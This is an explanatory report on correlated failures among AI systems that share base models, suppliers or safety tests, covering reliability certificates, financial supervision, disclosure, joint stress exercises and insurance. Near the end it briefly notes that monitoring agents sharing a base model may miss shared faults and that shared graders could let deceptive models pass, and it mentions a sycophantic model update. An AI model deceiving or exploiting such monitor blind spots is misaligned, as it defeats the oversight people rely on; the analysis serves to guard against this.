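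Two reviewers who consult the same AI assistant can also start to make the same mistakes. Suppose the reviewers and the assistant each miss 20% of faults, independently of each other. If the reviewers work without the assistant, 4% of faults get past both of them. If each reviewer follows the assistant's verdict on half of the faults, chosen at random, and decides alone on the other half, each still misses 20%, but 8% get past both. Their employer would see no decline in either reviewer's work, even though the two together now miss twice as many faults.

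People rely less on an AI's verdict if they are asked to reach their own first, according to research that Ghanem cites. Experts also become less vigilant when an automated system is nearly always right, and regain their vigilance when its reliability varies. The shop could therefore plant faults in code the AI has approved, which would keep reviewers alert and measure how many faults they find.

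### A guarantee that does not assume independence

Even after these precautions, a designer may need to state how reliable a team of agents is. Bhardwaj and colleagues developed a certificate for jobs in which every agent must succeed, giving a minimum success rate that holds however the agents' failures are related.

Suppose three agents each succeed on 60% of tasks and every pair succeeds together on 46.5%. The tasks that A and B both complete and the tasks that A and C both complete all fall within the 60% that A completes. These two groups must therefore overlap on at least 46.5% + 46.5% − 60% = 33% of tasks, where all three agents succeed. The individual success rates alone would not guarantee that all three ever succeed on the same task.

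With more agents, a computer can find the minimum by linear programming, a method for minimising a quantity subject to linear constraints. The inputs are records of which agents succeeded on each task. For four agents, there are 16 possible patterns of success and failure, and the unknowns are their probabilities:

minimise P(all four succeed)

subject to:

- every pattern's probability is at least 0, and the 16 add up to 1
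- for each measured group of agents, the patterns in which the whole group succeeds add up to a value within that group's confidence interval

The confidence intervals account for the limited number of tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues make them wide enough to give at least 95% confidence that every interval contains its true value.

They applied this to four copies of Mistral Small on 717 tasks. With the success rates of the four agents and their six pairs, the guaranteed minimum was 0.2455. Adding the rates at which each of the four groups of three succeeded together raised it to 0.4116. The minimum rose because the extra measurements ruled out many of the worse possibilities, not because the agents had become more reliable.

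All four agents succeeded together on 53.3% of the tasks. Counting those joint successes directly would support a minimum of about 0.50, which is higher than the certificate's. The linear program is therefore most useful when a designer has tested smaller groups of agents but not the whole team.

A common alternative is to assume a standard pattern of dependence and fit it to the data. In the three-agent example, one such model estimates that all three succeed 39% of the time, but the same individual and pairwise results could also occur with a true rate as low as 33%. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated that worst case and used the fitted model to calculate a minimum success rate that should have been correct in 95% of trials. It was correct in only 36% of trials with 250 tasks, and in 1% with 2,000, because more data made the estimate more precise without correcting the wrong assumption.

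The certificate still depends on the tasks being independent draws from the same kind of work the agents will do later. It doesn't apply to new models, a different mix of tasks or a different arrangement of agents, so a developer's update to the base model would require new measurements. The number of patterns doubles with each added agent, so the method is practical for small teams but not for hundreds of agents.

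## Rules and policies for dependence on shared suppliers

A designer can vary the agents in one system but can't decide how many companies train models or run data centres. Governments have some influence over that number, and many people want them to use it to bring in more competing suppliers. According to Eastern Eye, the rating agency Moody's warned that banks could develop a "systemic dependency" on a few AI providers, and suggested open-source models and partnerships with several providers as remedies. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the British parliament's science and technology committee, worries about national dependence. She says in The Straits Times' *Britain’s reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians* (2026) that American law gives Washington a "kill switch" over British public services that run on American clouds.

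People argue for more suppliers on two separate grounds: that services will keep running when a supplier fails, and that different suppliers' models will judge the same case differently, so the others won't repeat one model's mistake. Moody's and Onwurah are mainly concerned with the first. *The AI Resilience Challenge*, a November 2026 report by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, covers both. According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), it calls dependence on common suppliers "concentration risk" and the tendency of different systems to respond or fail alike "correlation risk". A policy can reduce one of these risks without reducing the other.

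### Competition measures and public models

The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) describes technology companies that sell chips, cloud services and models together and may set terms or prices that discourage customers from using a rival's technology. Competition authorities could ban such terms or make cloud companies help customers move their data and agents elsewhere.

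Easier switching between suppliers would shorten interruptions, but it might not make judgements more varied. Customers who can switch freely may all choose the top-ranked model. The hiring firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's analysis had the same incentive to share the more accurate ranking.

Governments could also help new developers enter the market. Suppose that, as a result, ten equally large developers replace three. The table uses the earlier formula for the average correlation in a market and assumes that the errors of two agents that use the same developer's models have a correlation of 0.5.

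| | Three developers | Ten developers |
|---|---|---|
| Users who lose service when one developer fails | 33% | 10% |
| Most independent agents a large group can equal, if ρ between developers is 0.1 | 4.3 | 7.1 |
| The same, if ρ between developers is 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

The first row improves no matter how similar the models are, as long as their developers don't share a cloud. Using models from different developers adds almost no variety in judgement if those models already make many of the same mistakes, as most comparisons suggest they do.

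Open-weight models mainly reduce firms' reliance on outside providers to run a model for them. The Financial Stability Board notes that small language models need far less computing power than large ones, which makes it practical for more firms to run their own copy. But if every bank downloads the same open model, they will all have its blind spots.

The British government supports models and infrastructure. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) reports that it is using a Sovereign AI Fund to invest in a more diverse range of AI technology, and that it published a Data Centre Covenant in October 2026. Data centres that meet the covenant's five tests, on energy costs, local communities, the environment, jobs and suppliers, and security, may qualify for faster access to grid power. None of the tests directly concerns which models the centres run. A British data centre could keep an American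 model running through a power failure in Virginia, but an American order like the one of June 2026 could still withdraw the model. Onwurah thinks Britain is unlikely to build a competitor to the American technology companies alone, and would rather it worked with France and Germany.

A publicly funded model would add varied judgement only if its makers trained it differently from commercial models. If they filtered the same web archive and used the same public sets of example answers, they might produce one more model with the same misconceptions. They could instead use material that commercial developers lack, such as national archives. The model would also have to be reasonably accurate, because a weak model can make a vote less accurate even when its errors are independent.

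### Supervision of critical suppliers in finance

Financial regulators have gone furthest in supervising shared suppliers directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which began to apply in January 2025, lets three EU-level regulators name critical technology suppliers. In November 2025 they named 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* explains that the regulators started from financial firms' registers of technology contracts. They can examine each supplier's governance, risk management and resilience. Britain named its first suppliers in mid-2026, when the EU total was still 19, according to Katten's *HM Treasury designates four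 critical third parties to the UK financial system*.

The British regime began on 13 July 2026 with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. The suppliers must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and keep regulators informed during major incidents.

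These duties address loss of service. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* says that oversight is "limited to the resilience of the services" that suppliers provide to British financial firms. If a model on Google's cloud began to reject reliable borrowers while the cloud worked normally, the banks using it would still be responsible for noticing. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine, so the regime doesn't yet cover an outage at either company unless a supervised cloud caused it. The Treasury can add suppliers later, though it expects the list to stay short.

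The FSB's 2025 proposals offer ways to track both dependence on suppliers and similar judgements, at least in principle. For dependence, the FSB suggests counting the critical AI services that rely on one supplier or on closely connected ones, and judging how easily firms could replace them. For similar judgements, it suggests counting the institutions that use each popular model or source of training data. This second count is only a proxy, and the FSB acknowledges that more direct measures, such as stress test results, do not yet exist.

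A working paper linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume, price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices. The link suggests that investors rely on ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT leads them all to make the same trades.

The FSB surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 replies from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Many respondents already tracked financial firms' dependence on outside AI suppliers, and several assessed concentration by identifying the suppliers firms used most. Only a few collected data on whether AI was making markets move together. Fewer than half collected data on AI every year, and none did so more often. An annual survey could show which banks use a model, but it would miss a faulty update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic, which OpenAI began to reverse within three days.

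### Disclosure of the model beneath a product

Buyers and regulators can't count shared models if vendors don't name the models they use. The FSB found that even among regulated firms, some report a supplier's model they have modified as a third party's, while others report it as their own. The Zurich and St. Gallen report recommends that companies map their dependence on models, data sources and infrastructure, because products that look separate can share them. In *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, the trade association techUK calls on the British government to map where essential services use AI and who is responsible for it.

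A useful disclosure would have to cover more than the model's name:

- the exact version, and the date of the last change
- the base model it derives from, and any models whose outputs the developer deliberately trained it on
- the companies that host it, including the cloud underneath
- any other models the product can switch to

With this information, the online shop would have seen before buying that its writing, reviewing and testing agents all ran on one model. The same kind of information could also explain why the Google and Writer models made nearly identical mistakes. But models with nothing in common on such a list may still share errors, so a buyer would also need to test them together.

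Disclosure also has drawbacks. Attackers could use a public list to see which products they could reach by exploiting one flaw, and vendors may regard their choice of model as a trade secret. A confidential register, perhaps building on the EU's registers of technology contracts, would reduce both problems. But a small buyer like the shop could not consult it, so vendors would also have to answer customers' questions privately.

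### Exercises for a model that fails while still running

*The AI Resilience Challenge* recommends testing whether essential work can continue when an AI system behaves unexpectedly. Companies that share a model would learn more by testing together.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped to write, asks those who build agents to analyse how errors could spread, accumulate and correlate through shared components. It asks deployers, the organisations that put agents to use, to test how agents behave together even if each has passed its own safety tests. It gives both groups joint responsibility for designing controls against correlated failures and for testing across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure. These recommendations are voluntary, and the report acknowledges that commercial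 secrecy can hinder joint tests.

Many of the specific measures the report describes are meant to stop a fault from spreading. For example, running each agent in its own isolated environment helps if one agent can infect another, but not if every agent already has the same fault because they share a model. The report also says that monitoring should run independently of the agent, and gives the example of extra agents that watch the main one. If the watching agents use the same base model as the main agent, they may miss faults they share with it.

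A financial regulator could run a joint exercise in five steps:

1. It picks a model that several banks use to assess loans, and asks the developer for an altered copy that ignores debts in foreign currencies.
2. Each bank connects the copy to a test version of its systems and feeds in past applications, some of them with such debts.
3. The banks' staff know that an exercise will take place, but not when it starts or what the fault is.
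4. The regulator records when each bank notices, how many bad loans it has approved by then, and whether it could cancel them.
5. The banks switch to their backup models, and the regulator checks whether these make the same mistake and could handle all the banks at once.

The exercise would show whether the backups differ where it matters, though it would not make the models more varied. It could also measure the value of sharing warnings. Suppose each of five banks approves 200 bad loans a day, and they notice the fault after 2, 5, 9, 10 and 14 days. They approve 8,000 bad loans in total if they keep quiet, but only 2,000 if the first bank warns the others immediately. For such warnings, techUK recommends adding AI to existing incident-reporting systems instead of creating new ones.

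### Why insurers care about shared models

Insurance works by pooling risks. If customers' losses are independent, an insurer can predict the total fairly well without knowing which customers will have a loss. Suppose it sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a €1 million claim. It expects ten claims a year and will get more than 20 in only about 0.15% of years, so €20 million is nearly always enough to cover a year's claims.

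If n is the number of policies, p the chance of a claim on each and ρ the correlation between any two customers' claims, the standard deviation of the total, as a fraction of the expected total, is:

√[(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / (np)]

Consider an insurer whose policies each have a 1% chance of a claim, with all claims the same size. If claims are independent, the standard deviation of the total is 31% of its expected value for 1,000 policies and 22% for 2,000, so the total becomes more predictable as the insurer sells more. If the correlation between claims is 0.1, the figure is about 315% in both cases, and selling more policies no longer makes the total more predictable. Claims can be correlated in this way because a faulty update to a popular model could cause hundreds of them at once.

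Insurers can limit their losses from floods by covering customers in different places, but this doesn't protect them from a flaw in an AI model that hospitals in Spain and shops in Canada both use. According to Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, a March 2026 paper by Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker that arranges insurance for insurers, warns that flaws in widely used models could cause losses across industries and countries at the same time, and that insurers' existing methods can't easily model such losses.

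The Zurich and St. Gallen report applies the same reasoning to models that only resemble each other. Its main warning for insurers is that the connection may emerge gradually, through claims, complaints and lawsuits at separate companies, rather than in a single event, according to Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026). An insurer could therefore keep selling cover for a shared fault long after the first claim. The report draws on interviews with 50 experts, 36 of them Zurich executives, so it is good evidence of what worries an insurer. It doesn't measure how often such failures happen or what they cost, which makes it weak evidence of the size of the risk.

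Insurance claims for AI losses have been modest so far. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) reports that AI would not be among the 20 largest causes of loss in Allianz Commercial's current claims data, though AI's part in a loss can be hard to identify. Much of the exposure is "silent", meaning that ordinary policies cover AI losses without mentioning them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company put the silent share at more than 90%, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). Some in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new AI insurance.

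AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies, according to Mreža's *Umjetna inteligencija je preskupa za osiguranje*. They feared thousands of simultaneous claims more than one large claim. Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen considers errors with clear causes and limited losses insurable, but thinks errors that hit many organisations together are harder to insure, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. Eling recommends narrow cover with low limits.

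Exclusions leave the loss with the company that uses the model. Hill and Pocock point out in *Smart Systems, Blind Spots* that this company often can't recover the money from the vendor, because contracts cap what vendors owe. The developer may have the least to lose, even though it could fix the fault once for everyone.

Insurers could instead limit their total cover for customers of any one base model. With a limit of €100 million, the insurer in the example could sell only 100 policies to users of the same model. Other users of that model would have to pay more elsewhere or choose a different model, which would give them a financial reason to diversify. The insurer would need to know which base model each product uses. It would still underestimate its risk if it treated similar models as independent.

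### The case for fewer suppliers

With more developers, more companies can make a dangerous mistake. Suppose each developer of highly capable models has a 2% chance a year of letting criminals steal one. The yearly chance of at least one theft is then 5.9% with three developers and 18.3% with ten. New companies may also have less money for security, and less experience with it, than established ones.

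Regulators can watch a few companies more closely than many. Three British authorities can keep in regular contact with nine critical suppliers, but probably not with hundreds. The FSB notes that well-resourced outside suppliers can improve a financial firm's resilience, and that using too many suppliers makes its systems more complex and harder to manage. Duplication is also expensive, because every additional developer needs computing power for training and every backup needs spare capacity.

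Open-weight models present the hardest trade-off. The Singapore Consensus puts them 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, and warns that their safeguards are fairly easy to remove and that nobody can recall the weights after release. This means that a bank with its own copy can keep using the model, but also that no government can withdraw the model if it proves dangerous.

Concentration can also weaken supervision. A regulator with good grounds to suspend a model may still hesitate if half the banks in the country need it. Moody's adds that dominant suppliers could raise their prices.

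The security objection is strongest against subsidising more developers of the most capable models, particularly if the new models would repeat the errors of existing ones. It is much weaker against adding a second cloud provider, making it easier to switch suppliers, or using a small open model for routine work, because these measures protect services without adding another frontier developer.

### Whether safety standards make models more alike

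Shared safety rules could make models more similar. The Singapore Consensus recommends that developers share filters to keep weapons-related text and child abuse material out of training data. It also describes shared testing tools, such as Anthropic's Petri, in which one AI agent creates test situations and other models score the results. OpenAI and Anthropic used Petri in a joint exercise, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it in its own tests.

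Some of the resulting similarity is intentional, because every model should refuse to help build a biological weapon, but the side effects can be dangerous. If a shared filter removed too much biology from the training data, every model might fail to recognise a suspicious laboratory order. If the models that score a shared test all overlook some kind of deception, developers could release several models that deceive in that way because each scored well.

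The evidence for such side effects is indirect. Goel and colleagues found that models became more alike after post-training, but they did not separate the effect of safety training from that of other post-training. Most benchmarks reward guessing, which could lead different developers' models to guess in the same way, but those benchmarks mainly measure ability, not safety. The configuration error at Irregular exposed three developers to the same accident without making their models more similar.

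An experiment could help settle whether training on the same safety examples leads models to make the same errors. Researchers would take untuned models from several developers and train one copy of each on a common set of safety examples and another on a set of the same size that no other model receives. They would count shared errors on tasks unrelated to safety. If the copies trained on the common set shared more errors, the common examples would be the likely cause.

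Standards bodies could specify what a model must do without prescribing the training examples, and have at least two organisations build the tests separately. Results from different tests would be harder to compare, but a fault that one test missed would be more likely to show up in another.
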